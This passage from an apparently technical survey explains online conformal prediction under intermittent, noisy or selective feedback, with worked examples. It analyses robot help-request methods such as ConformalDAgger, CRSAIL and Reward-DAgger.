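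The loss is larger for a miss than for a hit and includes a small penalty for large sets. Yang and colleagues prove that the miss rate exceeds the target α by at most the regret per step plus a term that shrinks with the length of the run. The main part of their bound is 4.15√(K ln K / T) multiplied by the range of the loss, where K is the number of thresholds and T is the number of steps. In their first experiment, with 200 thresholds, 50,000 steps and a target of 15%, this comes to about 36 percentage points. A miss rate of 51% would therefore be within the bound, although they suspect a sharper analysis would tighten it.

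The bound also allows intervals that are too wide. The penalty for size shrinks as the run gets longer, so in a long run hardly any fixed choice beats the set of all labels, which never misses. Low regret then pushes the miss rate towards zero rather than α. Gollapudi and colleagues similarly note that combining misses and size in one loss gives the method no separate guarantee on size.

The method did better in practice than its bound suggests. On ImageNet photographs, its miss rate approached the 15% target both with a fixed scoring function and with one that changed over time. With the changing function, the miss rate of Ge and colleagues' algorithm kept falling, a sign that it wasn't adapting. A method that saw every label had the smallest sets in both cases. In a second experiment, on predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections, the inputs changed after a third of the run. The miss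 rate of Yang and colleagues' method stayed below its 10% target, but the method produced larger sets than the one with full feedback.

All of these methods need feedback on misses, the steps where the right grasp isn't on the robot's list. If the person says nothing on those steps, every label is a hit, and an update that uses only labelled steps lowers the threshold until every step is a miss. The robot can count silence as a miss if the user always pays attention, but if the user sometimes looks away, silence could mean a hit or a miss.

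### Wrong reports

Reports of hits and misses can also be wrong. Suppose each report has a probability f of being wrong, whether the truth is a hit or a miss. The reported miss rate is then m(1 − f) + (1 − m)f. The update drives this to α, so the true miss rate settles at

m = (α − f) / (1 − 2f).

With α = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the true miss rate is 5.6%. At f = 0.1, it is zero. Above f = 0.1, false reports of misses alone exceed the 10% target, and the threshold rises without limit. Random mistakes in the feedback widen the intervals because there are about nine hits for every miss, so the person has many more chances to report a false miss than a false hit.

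One-sided mistakes can do the opposite. If a robot treats silence as approval, it records a hit whenever the person ignores a miss. If the person reacts to half of the misses and never to a hit, the recorded miss rate is half the true rate, so the true rate settles at 20% when the recorded rate settles at 10%.

In their work on corrupted feedback, Wang and colleagues bound the effect of any pattern of false reports. The bound depends on the difference between the number of false misses and the number of false hits, and on how far the false reports let the threshold drift. Their filtering scheme removes the drift by ignoring reports that can't be true because the threshold lies outside the range of possible scores. All other reports still enter the update uncorrected.

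Their second scheme adds a correction for the remaining reports. A report e is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. If each report is wrong with probability f, the scheme replaces e with (e − f)/(1 − 2f). At f = 0.1, a reported miss counts as 1.125 and a reported hit as −0.125. A true miss then counts as 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, the same as if reports were never wrong.

To estimate f, the method uses some steps for questions whose answers it already knows. It outputs every possible label on about 90% of these steps and none on the other 10%, so that these steps also have the target coverage. Any report that contradicts the known answer is false.

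In a test on 10,000 photographs from 100 classes, the method used 50 such steps. Without any correction, coverage rose close to 100% and the sets grew to include almost every class. Filtering reduced both coverage and set size, and the full correction brought coverage close to the 90% target with much smaller sets.

If the true f is 0.1, an estimate from fifty questions has a standard error of about 0.04. An estimate of 0.14 would raise the true miss rate from 10% to 14%. A person might also notice that an interval covers the entire workspace and answer more carefully than usual, which would make the estimate of f too low.

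False reports are easier to correct when they come in long stretches, as they might with a stuck sensor. In an experiment on predicting how people rate photographs, Wang and colleagues made half of all reports wrong. If these errors had been independent, the reports would have carried no information. Because the errors persisted, a single question could show whether the current reports were true or reversed, and the method relied on that answer until the next question. Coverage stayed near the target when questions were frequent, but drifted above the target when they were rare, because the last answer was often out of date.

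Labels themselves can also be wrong. If random labels replace a share ε of the true ones, as in the work of Xi and colleagues, the long-run miss rate can fall short of the target by

[ε / (1 − ε)] × [(1 − α) − average share of all labels in the set].

If 5% of the labels are random (ε = 0.05), the target miss rate is 10% (α = 0.1) and the prediction sets are small, the true miss rate is 5.3%, which is 4.7 percentage points below the target. The correction for this assumes that the random labels are drawn uniformly from a finite list, which poorly describes the errors made by an unsteady hand on a controller.

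### Unsteady hands and equally good actions

The score measures the distance from the robot's proposal to the action the person recorded, which may differ from the one they intended. Suppose the policy's error relative to the intended action has a standard deviation of 3 mm, and the person's hand adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 mm. If both are normally distributed, the recorded error has a standard deviation of 5 mm, and 90% coverage requires a threshold of 8.2 mm. A threshold of 4.9 mm would be enough to cover the intended action 90% of the time, and the 8.2 mm threshold covers it 99.4% of the time. In the whiteboard experiment, the robot was uncertain about an expert who hadn't changed technique, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to noise in the virtual-reality control.

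Zhao and colleagues use signed errors, with separate thresholds for the two sides of each coordinate, so if a controller has a constant offset and always reads 5 mm too far to the right, the interval widens only on the right. They update each side with a target miss rate of 10%. Because a label can miss on either side, the total miss rate for a single coordinate is up to 20%. A 10% target for the whole interval would require 5% per side.

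A large score doesn't always mean the robot was wrong. Suppose the robot can pass a cup 30 mm to the left or right of its centre, and both routes are equally good. If the policy always proposes the left route and the expert picks a side at random, the score is 60 mm on half of the steps. The threshold rises to 60 mm, and the interval then includes the cup.

A policy that samples its actions, such as the diffusion model Zhao and colleagues used, may propose both routes if the demonstrations contain both. The score could then be the distance from the label to the nearest of several sampled actions, which turns the prediction set into several smaller intervals. If each sample is equally likely to take either side, three samples all miss the expert's side 12.5% of the time, which is still too often for a 10% target. With four samples, this falls to 6.25%, and the threshold no longer has to be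 large enough to span the cup. The guarantee still holds because the score is still bounded.

Having several equally good actions also affects who gives feedback and when. A supervisor who sees the robot take a different safe route has no reason to intervene, so the miss goes unlabelled. The true miss rate may then be far above 10% without harming the task. Labels alone don't show whether the unlabelled misses were harmless or the supervisor overlooked real mistakes.

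### What the remedies cost

If the robot knew how often the person responds to misses (a) and to hits (b), it could correct the weights by dividing the update by a after a labelled miss and by b after a labelled hit. It could do this because the label shows which rate applies. The threshold would then move by γ(err_t − α) on average, as it does under full labels.

But the robot can't determine a and b from unprompted labels. Twenty labelled misses could be half of 40 misses or a tenth of 200. At best, the robot can work with a plausible range. If the person is at most twice as likely to respond to one outcome as to the other, a labelled miss rate of 10% implies a true rate between 5.3% and 18.2%. To keep the true rate at or below 10%, the robot would have to aim for 5.3% on the labelled steps, which would make its intervals wider than necessary if the person responds equally to both outcomes.

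Random checks remove the need for such assumptions. At each step, the robot asks for a label with a fixed probability r, whatever is happening, and updates its threshold only from the answers, with p = r. It can still use the person's unprompted interventions to retrain the policy. The checks also let the robot estimate the response rates. For example, if the checks give a miss rate of 20% and the person corrects misses on 10% of all steps without being asked, then a is about 50%.

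The person has to answer every check, or at least skip checks only for reasons unrelated to misses. At r = 0.05, a run of 1,000 steps has about 50 checks. If each one takes ten steps of switching and one step of steering, as in the earlier examples, the checks take about 550 steps of the person's time.

Rare checks also have large weights, so with γ = 5 mm, a single miss found by a check raises the threshold by 90 mm. A smaller γ would reduce this jump but loosen the guarantee.

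A coverage guarantee can also apply only to a stated subset of steps, such as those on which the robot acts alone. Sale and Ramdas (2025) distinguish two such guarantees in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*. Selection-conditional coverage means that, whenever the selection rule picks a step, the interval contains the label with probability at least 1 − α. The other guarantee limits the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the label.

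Ordinary conformal prediction can fail on a selected subset of cases even when the full data are exchangeable, because the new case is selected for a reason that may not apply to the calibration cases. If selection also depends on earlier selections, as when a robot acts alone only after several steps without a request, the calibration cases affect whether the new case is selected, but the new case does not affect whether they were. Sale and Ramdas show that an earlier method, presented as guaranteeing selection-conditional coverage, does not account for part of this asymmetry.

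Their solution keeps only the old cases that every selection rule so far would have treated the same way as the new one. This restores exchangeability but can leave very few cases. In a simulation with 10 cases collected beforehand and up to 20 collected during the run, about 18% of the intervals were infinite, even though the target miss rate was 40%. A finite interval requires only two calibration cases at that rate, compared with nine at a 10% target.

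The method in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) reorders the data to avoid discarding so many cases. For each possible label, it shuffles the old and new cases many times and keeps the orders that would have led to the same selection. The label stays in the prediction set if its score is not unusually large compared with the scores of the cases that come last in those orders. The guarantee holds even when the selection rule uses all past labels and the current observation. In their experiments, infinite sets were less common than with Sale and Ramdas's method.

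Zheng and Jin still require exchangeable data and a label for every past case, so an expert shift would invalidate their guarantee. Both methods also require a rule that decides before anyone knows the current label. They can cover steps where the robot chooses to act alone, but not steps where a supervisor stays silent after seeing the robot's action, because that silence depends on the robot's error.

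If the robot's expert may change, a simpler option is to run quantile tracking only on the selected steps, including random checks. The long-run guarantee then applies to those steps without any assumption about how the expert behaves. The bound uses the number of selected steps as the run length, so if the rule selects 300 steps out of 1,000, the bound is more than three times as large as with all 1,000.

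## Using the interval's width to decide when to ask for help

A robot that adjusts its interval from the labels it receives can also use the interval to decide when to request more. The interval is wide when the policy's proposals have recently been far from the expert's actions, so the robot can ask for help whenever the width exceeds a limit. Zhao and colleagues use this rule in ConformalDAgger, the method they tested on the whiteboard.

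### One episode, step by step

At the start of each episode, the robot sets a lower threshold q_lo and an upper threshold q_hi for every coordinate of the action. Both were 0.01 in the two main robot experiments. The robot then repeats five steps:

1. The policy proposes an action a for the current observation.
2. In each coordinate, the robot forms the interval from a − q_lo to a + q_hi.
3. It computes an overall width u, the length of the vector whose entries are the widths of the separate intervals.
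4. It compares u with a limit τ and either asks the expert or acts alone. The expert may also step in without being asked.
5. If a label arrives, intermittent quantile tracking moves the thresholds. Otherwise they stay where they are.

After the episode, the robot adds the labelled steps to its training data, retrains the policy and resets the thresholds.

For three coordinates with intervals 20 mm wide, u is √3 × 20, or about 35 mm. The two sides of an interval have separate scores. If a is the policy's proposed action and y is the expert's action, the upper score is y − a and the lower score is a − y. Suppose the policy proposes 40 mm, both thresholds are 6 mm and the expert moves to 50 mm. The upper score is 10 mm, which is above the threshold and counts as a miss, so the upper threshold rises. The lower score is −10 mm, which counts as a hit, so the lower threshold falls slightly.

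A miss is a score above its threshold, but the paper prints the error indicator with the inequality reversed, so that a score below the threshold counts as an error. Taken literally, this would widen the interval after every hit and narrow it after every miss. It also contradicts the paper's definition of the prediction set, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

The update also needs the probability of receiving a label, and now there are two ways to get one. Let pʰ be the probability that the expert steps in unasked and pʳ the probability that the robot asks. Zhao and colleagues assume that the expert answers every request. If the two events are independent given the current observation, then

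p_t = pʰ + pʳ − pʰpʳ.

With a hard limit, pʳ is either 0 or 1. If unprompted feedback arrives 20% of the time, the formula therefore gives the weights of 1 and 5 used on the whiteboard. At α = 0.1 and γ = 1 mm, a labelled miss raises the threshold by 0.9 mm if the robot asked and by 4.5 mm if it didn't. The width depends only on earlier labels, so the robot can compute p_t before the next label arrives, as the proof for intermittent labels requires.

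The simulations used a soft limit instead:

pʳ = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u − τ))),

with β = 100 and τ = 0.06. The robot asks half of the time at a width of 0.06, 12% of the time at 0.04 and 88% of the time at 0.08.

### The simulated arm

In the simulation, a robot arm carries a cup to where a simulated expert wants it. The policy receives the gripper's position and open-or-closed state over the last three steps, and outputs the next position and state. The expert first gave ten noisy demonstrations with one goal. The arm then went through 15 deployment episodes, and in the main test the expert switched to a different goal at episode 5. The expert labelled 20% of steps without being asked.

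Zhao and colleagues averaged the results over five random seeds and compared ConformalDAgger with three earlier methods. EnsembleDAgger combined the disagreement among three networks with a classifier that predicts large gaps between the robot's and the expert's actions. SafeDAgger used only such a classifier. LazyDAgger also used one to decide when the expert should take over, but returned control to the robot only once the two actions had become much closer.

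When the goal changed, the share of steps with expert feedback rose from about 20% to about 60% under ConformalDAgger and stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy came closer to the expert's new behaviour, in single actions and over whole trajectories.

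EnsembleDAgger doesn't produce prediction intervals, so the researchers built them from three standard deviations of the networks' outputs. A miss rate of 100% therefore means that the networks all gave similar outputs, directed toward the old goal. A larger multiple would have given fewer misses, but the method provides no way to choose one.

The robot responds quickly because of the settings, and a single label can be enough to make it start asking. The simulated expert moves at most 0.01 per step in any coordinate, so if the robot heads for the old goal at the same speed, their next positions differ by at most 0.02. The step size is 0.6 times the largest recent error. In a new episode, all four coordinates of the action have intervals 0.02 wide, so the overall width u is 0.04, the probability of asking pʳ is 12%, and p_t is about 0.3. If the largest recent error is 0.02 and one label misses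 in two coordinates, each of the two thresholds it exceeds rises from 0.01 to about 0.047. The overall width then becomes 0.076, and the probability of asking rises to 83%.

These extra labels make the learning results harder to interpret. ConformalDAgger's policy may have adapted faster than EnsembleDAgger's because the robot asked at better moments or just because it asked about twice as often. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra feedback. The comparison with LazyDAgger is stronger evidence that the timing of the requests mattered, since ConformalDAgger adapted quickly with fewer interventions. It would also have been useful to compare ConformalDAgger with a robot that asked at random on the same share of steps.

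In a second test, the goal moved at episodes 5, 8 and 11. ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger asked for help about equally often after the first and last moves, but ConformalDAgger asked more after the middle one. EnsembleDAgger had a higher miss rate throughout, and its policy adapted more slowly on average. The researchers suspect that ConformalDAgger did better because it asked at a more consistent rate across random seeds.

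When the expert never changed, total feedback stayed near the 20% that came unasked for all the methods, although LazyDAgger asked slightly more. In another test, where the expert kept the same goal but the arm started from a new position, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed similarly, and marginally better than the other two. An ensemble should detect this kind of change, because the new starting position leads to unfamiliar inputs.

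When the expert labelled 50% or 90% of steps unprompted and never changed goals, ConformalDAgger's miss rate unexpectedly rose above the target. The many hits narrowed the intervals too far, and the episodes were too short for later misses to correct the average. When the expert did change goals and labelled 90% of steps, all the methods learned the new goal quickly, so when they asked for help hardly mattered.

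The researchers also tested nut assembly, a standard simulated task in which the robot picks up a ring and places it over a peg. The initial policy still performed poorly after 30 demonstrations, and ConformalDAgger responded by asking for help more often than the other methods. It reached a higher success rate without help, both when the peg stayed in place and when it moved. But it again gathered more labels, which may explain the higher success rate.

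### Choosing the limit

The coverage guarantee doesn't determine where to set τ. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.06 because at that value the robot asked some questions, but not too many, before the expert changed goals. Choosing τ this way on a real robot requires a period in which the user knows the expert hasn't changed goals.

In a sensitivity test with three random seeds, a limit of 0.03 made both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger ask 70% to 80% of the time in the first episode. ConformalDAgger's starting thresholds alone explain its rate. The initial width of 0.04 exceeds the limit, so the robot asks with a probability of 73%, and the total probability of getting a label is 78%.

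At a limit of 0.09, EnsembleDAgger did not detect the new goal and kept making wrong predictions. ConformalDAgger's miss rate was fairly stable for limits from 0.03 to 0.15. At 0.18 and 0.21, it could fail to request any help, so only the expert's unprompted labels would update the thresholds. Because those labels still provide calibration and training data, a poorly chosen limit did less harm to ConformalDAgger than to EnsembleDAgger.

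### The whiteboard

The whiteboard experiment used an arm with seven joints and a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of movements by starting with a random sequence and gradually removing the noise. After its initial training, the robot performed the task 25 times and then retrained. The thresholds applied only to the hand's position, not its orientation. The step size was 0.15 times the largest recent error, and the limit was 0.07.

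When the interval's width exceeded the limit, the robot stopped and displayed an alert on a screen, and the expert then steered it for 16 steps. The interface also prompted the expert at random times to simulate help that the robot had not requested.

With the zigzagging expert, the requests added up to about 35 steps of human control, or little more than two takeovers. In the episode that Zhao and colleagues examined in detail, the intervals became wide enough to trigger a request about halfway through. With the expert who kept to straight strokes, the width never reached the limit.

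EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked for help only slightly more often after the change. EnsembleDAgger used the spread of three actions drawn from the diffusion policy. LazyDAgger asked about as much as ConformalDAgger in some episodes but not consistently, so it collected less data on the new technique. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy produced a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger's or SafeDAgger's.

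The evidence comes from one task and consists of a count of interventions and a visual comparison of the resulting strokes. It shows that the interval's width can trigger requests for help on a real arm, but the researchers don't report a miss rate for the whiteboard, so it's unclear how well the intervals were calibrated there. In an earlier draft, they note that DAgger's performance guarantees are hard to extend to occasional feedback and a changing expert. A policy may therefore have well-calibrated intervals and still fail to improve with retraining.

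The limit also determines the smallest change the robot can detect. If the lengths are in metres, the starting intervals are 20 mm wide and the limit is 70 mm. When only the sideways interval grows, it must reach 64 mm before the overall width exceeds 70 mm. A zigzag of 20 mm to either side needs an interval of only about 40 mm, so the robot could widen its interval to cover the new strokes without asking for help.

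### The width looks backwards

ConformalDAgger's thresholds don't depend on the current observation. Between labels, the interval moves with the policy's proposal but keeps the same width, whether the sponge is in free space or about to touch the board. The robot therefore can't anticipate a difficulty it hasn't yet been corrected on.

The timing of the requests for help can even be the reverse of what the user wants. In the earlier cycle of nine accurate approach steps and one large error at contact, the threshold falls throughout the approach and rises only after the miss, so the interval is narrowest at contact, where the policy is worst. With a label at every step, γ = 1 mm and a single threshold for both sides, the threshold falls from 6.3 mm just after one contact to 5.4 mm at the next. If the limit on the width is 12 mm, the robot asks for help on the first three approach steps and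 never at contact.

A robot with a hard limit also needs someone else to provide the first label. If the interval is narrow and the expert never steps in, the robot receives no labels, so the width never changes and the robot never asks. The coverage guarantee then no longer applies, because the observation probability is zero. With a soft limit, the robot still asks sometimes, but at a width near zero it does so on only about one step in 400. Random checks would solve this problem for either kind of limit.

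Separate thresholds for the two sides create another difficulty, because the width then measures how much the errors vary rather than how large they are. Suppose the expert always holds the sponge 30 mm to the right of the robot's proposal. Both thresholds start at 10 mm, the robot asks for help when the interval is wider than 30 mm, γ is 1 mm, and the expert labels 20% of steps without being asked. Each of these unrequested labels raises the right threshold by 4.5 mm and lowers the left one by 0.5 mm. After three of them, the interval is 32 mm wide and the robot starts asking at every step. Eight requests later, the right threshold has passed 30 mm and the interval covers the expert's action.

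The left threshold keeps falling because the expert never goes left. After about 85 requests, it reaches zero and the width is back at the limit. The update as described doesn't prevent the threshold from becoming negative. In the long run, the interval shrinks to a narrow band around the expert's position, 30 mm from the robot's proposal. The robot would then have good coverage and little reason to ask, even though every action it proposed was wrong.

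Resetting the thresholds at each episode limits this problem, and retraining should eventually correct a constant offset. More directly, the robot could decide when to ask for help using the distance from its proposal to the farthest end of the interval, which stays near 30 mm in this example. Signed scores also range from −B to B, not from 0 to B as the printed theorem assumes, so the repaired bound on the expected miss rate is (2B + γ/p)/(γT).

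Even perfect long-run coverage doesn't determine how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone, because the overall miss rate includes the steps on which it asked for help. The intervals on those steps are wide, so the expert's action is more likely to lie inside them. If the robot asks on 60% of steps and has no misses on them, an overall miss rate of 10% allows misses on 25% of the steps it handles alone. A user who wants to limit mistakes on the steps the robot handles alone has to calibrate on them separately.

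### Several coordinates at once

For a position in three dimensions, ConformalDAgger has six bounds, an upper and a lower one for each coordinate. Zhao and colleagues describe the same update for every bound, without dividing the 10% target miss rate among them. If each bound misses on 10% of steps and the misses never coincide, the expert's position falls outside the box on 60% of steps, so the box is guaranteed to contain it on only 40%.

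Actual coverage is probably higher. If each coordinate misses on 20% of steps, joint coverage is 80% when the three coordinates always miss together and 0.8³, or 51%, when they miss independently. The policy also predicts 16 positions at a time, and bounding them all separately would take 96 bounds, too many for this argument to guarantee any coverage.

The simulation's miss rate settled at 20%, which would match two bounds of 10% each on a single coordinate. But the paper doesn't explain how its miss rate combines the coordinates, and short episodes could also have raised the rate.

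Dividing α by six would guarantee 90% coverage for the whole box, but the box would narrow very slowly. Each bound would have a target miss rate of 1.67%, so it would take 59 labelled hits to undo the effect of one labelled miss. At p = 0.2, that is about 300 steps, longer than an episode in the simulation.

A single score for the whole action avoids the division. For example, the score could be the largest of the three absolute errors, and a single threshold would give a cube around the proposed position. A label outside the cube in any direction would count as one miss, so the usual proof would give 90% joint coverage at α = 0.1. If some coordinates normally have larger errors, the score can divide each error by its typical size before taking the largest.

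### Intervals that depend on the situation

*Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) combines a single score of this kind with intervals that change from state to state. A person uses a joystick that moves in only two directions to steer an assistive robot arm with seven joints. A network translates the joystick input and the arm's state into joint velocities, but this translation may not match what the person intended.

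The network also learns to predict a low and a high quantile for each joint, using the pinball loss. The distances from its proposal to these quantiles are its own estimates of the possible error. They can be wide where the demonstrations vary and narrow where they agree. The method then asks by what factor it would have to stretch all of these margins to include the intended action in every joint. This factor is the nonconformity score:

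s = the largest value of (error in joint j) / (predicted margin for joint j).

Suppose the network predicts a margin of 2 units for one joint and 10 for another, and the errors are 3 and 5. The ratios of error to margin are 1.5 and 0.5, and the score is the larger one, 1.5. Adaptive conformal inference uses the scores to choose a common multiplier for the margins. With a multiplier of 2, the margins become 4 and 20. The margins still change at every step with the network's predictions.

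The first tests used training data with several styles of movement. Half of the demonstrations showed a cup being picked up by the handle, and half by the lip. For a user who always used the lip, the network's uncalibrated intervals covered 52.7% of the intended actions, and the calibrated ones covered 92.6%. In a task of reaching for one of two objects, calibration raised coverage from 82.1% to 91.9% for a user who moved directly, and from 68.8% to 90.2% for one who took long detours.

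Another set of tests used demonstrations with imprecise movements. The first task was simple navigation on a grid, and the target coverage was 90%. The table compares the calibrated intervals with the network's uncalibrated ones and with intervals of one standard deviation from an ensemble of five networks.

| Task | Calibrated: coverage | Calibrated: mean width | Uncalibrated: coverage | Uncalibrated: mean width | Ensemble: coverage | Ensemble: mean width |
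|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 92.7% | 0.860 | 91.0% | 0.689 | 81.7% | 0.697 |
| Reaching | 89.0% | 0.009 | 99.4% | 0.012 | 100% | 0.745 |
| Cup | 93.8% | 0.044 | 40.2% | 0.035 | 100% | 0.742 |

The ensemble covered every action in the two arm tasks, but its intervals were about 17 times as wide as the calibrated ones for the cup task and more than 80 times as wide for the reaching task. Calibration brought coverage close to the target in all three tasks. Calibration was less successful within a single short trajectory. Some users gave joystick inputs that differed from those in training, and the uncalibrated intervals covered less than 10% of their intended actions. Calibration raised that coverage toward 90% but didn't reach it.

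Zhao and colleagues also tested the width as a warning signal, again with the imprecise demonstrations. They flagged inputs whose intervals exceeded a limit tuned for each task. The mean error was 0.680 for flagged inputs versus 0.040 for the others on the grid, 0.014 versus 0.006 for reaching, and 0.018 versus 0.010 for the cup. Wide intervals therefore indicated larger errors, but the researchers didn't test whether asking for help on the flagged inputs improved anything.

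The cup results suggest that some requests would have been wasted. The method flagged the path towards the cup, where people move loosely because there is plenty of room, and had its narrowest intervals at the handle, where precision matters most. The method also can't distinguish a sloppy movement from a choice between two good ones, although the robot would need to ask a different question in each case.

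Intervals that vary with the state help with foreseeable difficulties, but after an expert shift they can make the robot ask for help in the wrong states. Suppose the straight-stroke demonstrations lead the network to predict a margin of 5 mm during the approach and 1 mm at contact. If the expert now moves 30 mm to one side at contact, the multiplier must reach 30 to cover the label. The approach interval then extends 150 mm to either side, so the robot would ask for help mostly during the approach, where the expert hasn't changed anything. The labels correct the multiplier, but the relative widths still come from the old demonstrations until the network retrains.

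The teleoperation tests also assumed a label at every step. Intermittent quantile tracking could use the same score, but the bound would be loose. The method doesn't let a predicted margin fall below 0.001, and joint velocities range from −1 to 1, so the score can be as high as 2,000. The intermittent version of adaptive conformal inference avoids this large constant but can produce infinite intervals.

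### Asking in unfamiliar states

A robot can also ask for help with states that the expert's data don't cover. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) proposes a rule for this, CRSAIL, which scores each state by its distance to the fifth-nearest state in the expert's data. The robot runs a whole episode alone and then asks the expert to label the states whose scores exceed a cut-off R, so nobody has to take over while it moves.

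CRSAIL sets R by split conformal prediction on states that the initial policy visits, which requires no labels. Here α is the nominal share of states to ask about and is unrelated to the miss rate. In the experiments α was 0.93 or 0.95, which made R low enough to mark almost all of the initial policy's states as new. The robot asked far fewer questions than α implies, because R stayed fixed while the growing dataset covered more of the states. Recalibrating R with each new policy would have kept the rate of questions roughly constant.

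The method worked well on two of three simulated tasks, with other trained policies as the expert. On a double pendulum, it used 3.4% as many labels as DAgger, which has the expert label every state, and 65% fewer than ThriftyDAgger, which used the fewest of the earlier methods on that task. On a task of pushing an object to a target, it used 48% fewer labels than EnsembleDAgger. It reached expert-level reward in every run of both tasks.

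On the third task, controlling a hopping robot, CRSAIL needed about a third more labels than ThriftyDAgger. The expert usually fell after a few hops, so its data contained both successful and failing movements. Closeness to those data was therefore a less reliable sign that the learner could handle a state.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues treat the conformal guarantee as an idealization because neighbouring states are dependent and the policy keeps changing. They also describe CRSAIL and ConformalDAgger as complementary. CRSAIL can flag a new starting position before the robot has made any mistakes there, but it doesn't use the expert's actions. If the expert switches to zigzags on a familiar whiteboard, the states stay close to the old data, so the robot doesn't ask for help.

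Distances are also harder to measure between camera images than between the states in these tasks, which were each described by 9 to 23 numbers. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) raise this objection to earlier nearest-neighbour rules in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*.

### Learning when the expert would step in

Cai and colleagues instead train a network to predict when the expert would intervene. It scores a state together with the robot's proposed action. On labelled states, the training target is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the robot's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. Training also passes high scores back to earlier states, so the robot can ask for help before it reaches a state where it's likely to go wrong.

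The robot requests help when the score is in the top 5% of scores for states it has handled itself. The expert then stays in control until the two actions are close again. Because the cut-off is a percentile, about 5% of the stored states always lie above it, so any reduction in human effort as the policy improves must come mainly from shorter takeovers or fewer visits to difficult states.

In a driving simulator, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. The policy trained with this mechanism reached its destination in 82% of test drives, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. In a grid navigation task, it succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 38% and 42% for those two methods, and used about 400 expert steps while they used 2,000. Without the look-ahead part of its training, success in the driving task fell to 57%.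 Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from anticipating mistakes, which ConformalDAgger can't do with its interval width.

All the experts in these tests were neural networks, and the researchers assume that the expert acts correctly. The learned rule also has no coverage guarantee. After an expert shift, the learned rule's stored labels would still mark straight strokes as correct, so the robot would need enough zigzag labels to outweigh them. ConformalDAgger can respond after one or two labels because it gives recent errors more influence.

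### Asking when progress stops

The expert's action matters less if the user mainly wants to know whether the task is failing. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate from camera images how much of a task the robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help if this estimate drops sharply over a short period, for example when an object slips, or stops rising over a longer one. The rule doesn't use the policy's outputs, so it needs no recalibration when the policy changes.

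The rule was tested on a real arm with human operators, using the same settings for all tasks. The table gives the arm's success rate without help before and after two rounds of corrections. Diff-DAgger, one of the comparison methods, measures uncertainty by how poorly a diffusion policy reconstructs its own proposed action.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
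| Stacking blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Moving bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Emptying a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each rate comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes a rate by five percentage points, and many of the differences are uncertain. But Reward-DAgger improved on all four tasks, and it rarely interrupted successful attempts, whereas the other two methods often did.

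Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule reacts only after a failure has begun to show, and that the robot may keep repeating failed grasps for several seconds before it asks for help. The rule is therefore unsuitable where a first mistake is dangerous. It would probably also miss the switch to zigzags, because straight strokes still remove the line and the estimated progress keeps rising.

A robot could ask for help when the interval is wide, the state is unfamiliar or progress has stalled, and combining these signals wouldn't break the coverage guarantee. If each rule uses only information available before the label arrives, p_t is 1 whenever any rule triggers a request. On all other steps, p_t is the probability of an unprompted label or a random check, which has to stay above zero.

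## Choosing which labels to pay for

Each request gets the robot help with the current step and a label for calibration. The best steps for these two purposes can differ, because the robot most needs help where it is likely to be wrong, but learns most about its miss rate where it can't tell whether its interval will miss. Requests also take the person's time, so the robot can make only a limited number and has to choose when to ask.

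When the robot requests labels at random, the weighting is valid regardless of what the person would have done without being asked, because the robot sets the request probability p_t. If the robot asks just as the person was about to take over, the label keeps its usual weight.

The probability of asking for a label can depend on any information the robot has before it draws a random number to decide whether to ask, such as the camera image, the interval's width or the number of requests left, as long as the probability stays above zero and the person answers when asked.

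### Asking or acting

In Skalse and colleagues' method, online conformal prediction with queries, the system either outputs a prediction set or requests the label, but not both. One of their examples is a monitor that screens inputs to a language model and passes some to a person. The monitor gets the right answer for those inputs, but no feedback on whether its prediction sets for the others contained the right answer. A robot has the same problem if it gets labels only on steps where it hands over control.

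Coverage here is the share of all steps on which the system outputs a set that contains the label. A step on which the robot requests a label counts as a miss, so a robot that asks on 10% of steps can't exceed 90% coverage.

The method chooses among a fixed list of candidate thresholds. Skalse and colleagues mostly work with classifiers, but they also describe a version for intervals. Suppose the error is at most 50 mm and the candidates are 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mm. At each step, a candidate q has the reward

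R(q) = 1 − (q/50)(1 − β) if the interval contains the label,
R(q) = 0 if it doesn't.

A request has a reward of zero. The user chooses β, which acts as the desired coverage. With β = 0.9 and an error of 12 mm, the candidates of 0 and 10 mm get a reward of 0, 20 mm gets 0.96, and the wider ones get 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90.

The widest candidate always contains the label, so it gets at least β on every step, and the best fixed candidate gets at least βT over T steps. Regret is the amount by which the method's own total falls short of the best candidate's. Only covered steps have any reward, and never more than 1, so there are at least as many covered steps as the method's total reward. Hence

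coverage ≥ β − regret/T.

The robot can calculate the rewards only when it asks, which it does with a fixed probability ε. It keeps an estimated total for every candidate. On a step without a request, it adds 1 to each total. On a step with a request, it adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε. The average addition is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × [1 − (1 − R)/ε] = R,

so the estimate is right on average. At ε = 0.1, a request that reveals an error of 12 mm adds 0.6 to the total for 20 mm and subtracts 9 from the total for 10 mm. Adding R/ε on requests and nothing otherwise would also be right on average, but the proof needs additions that never exceed 1.

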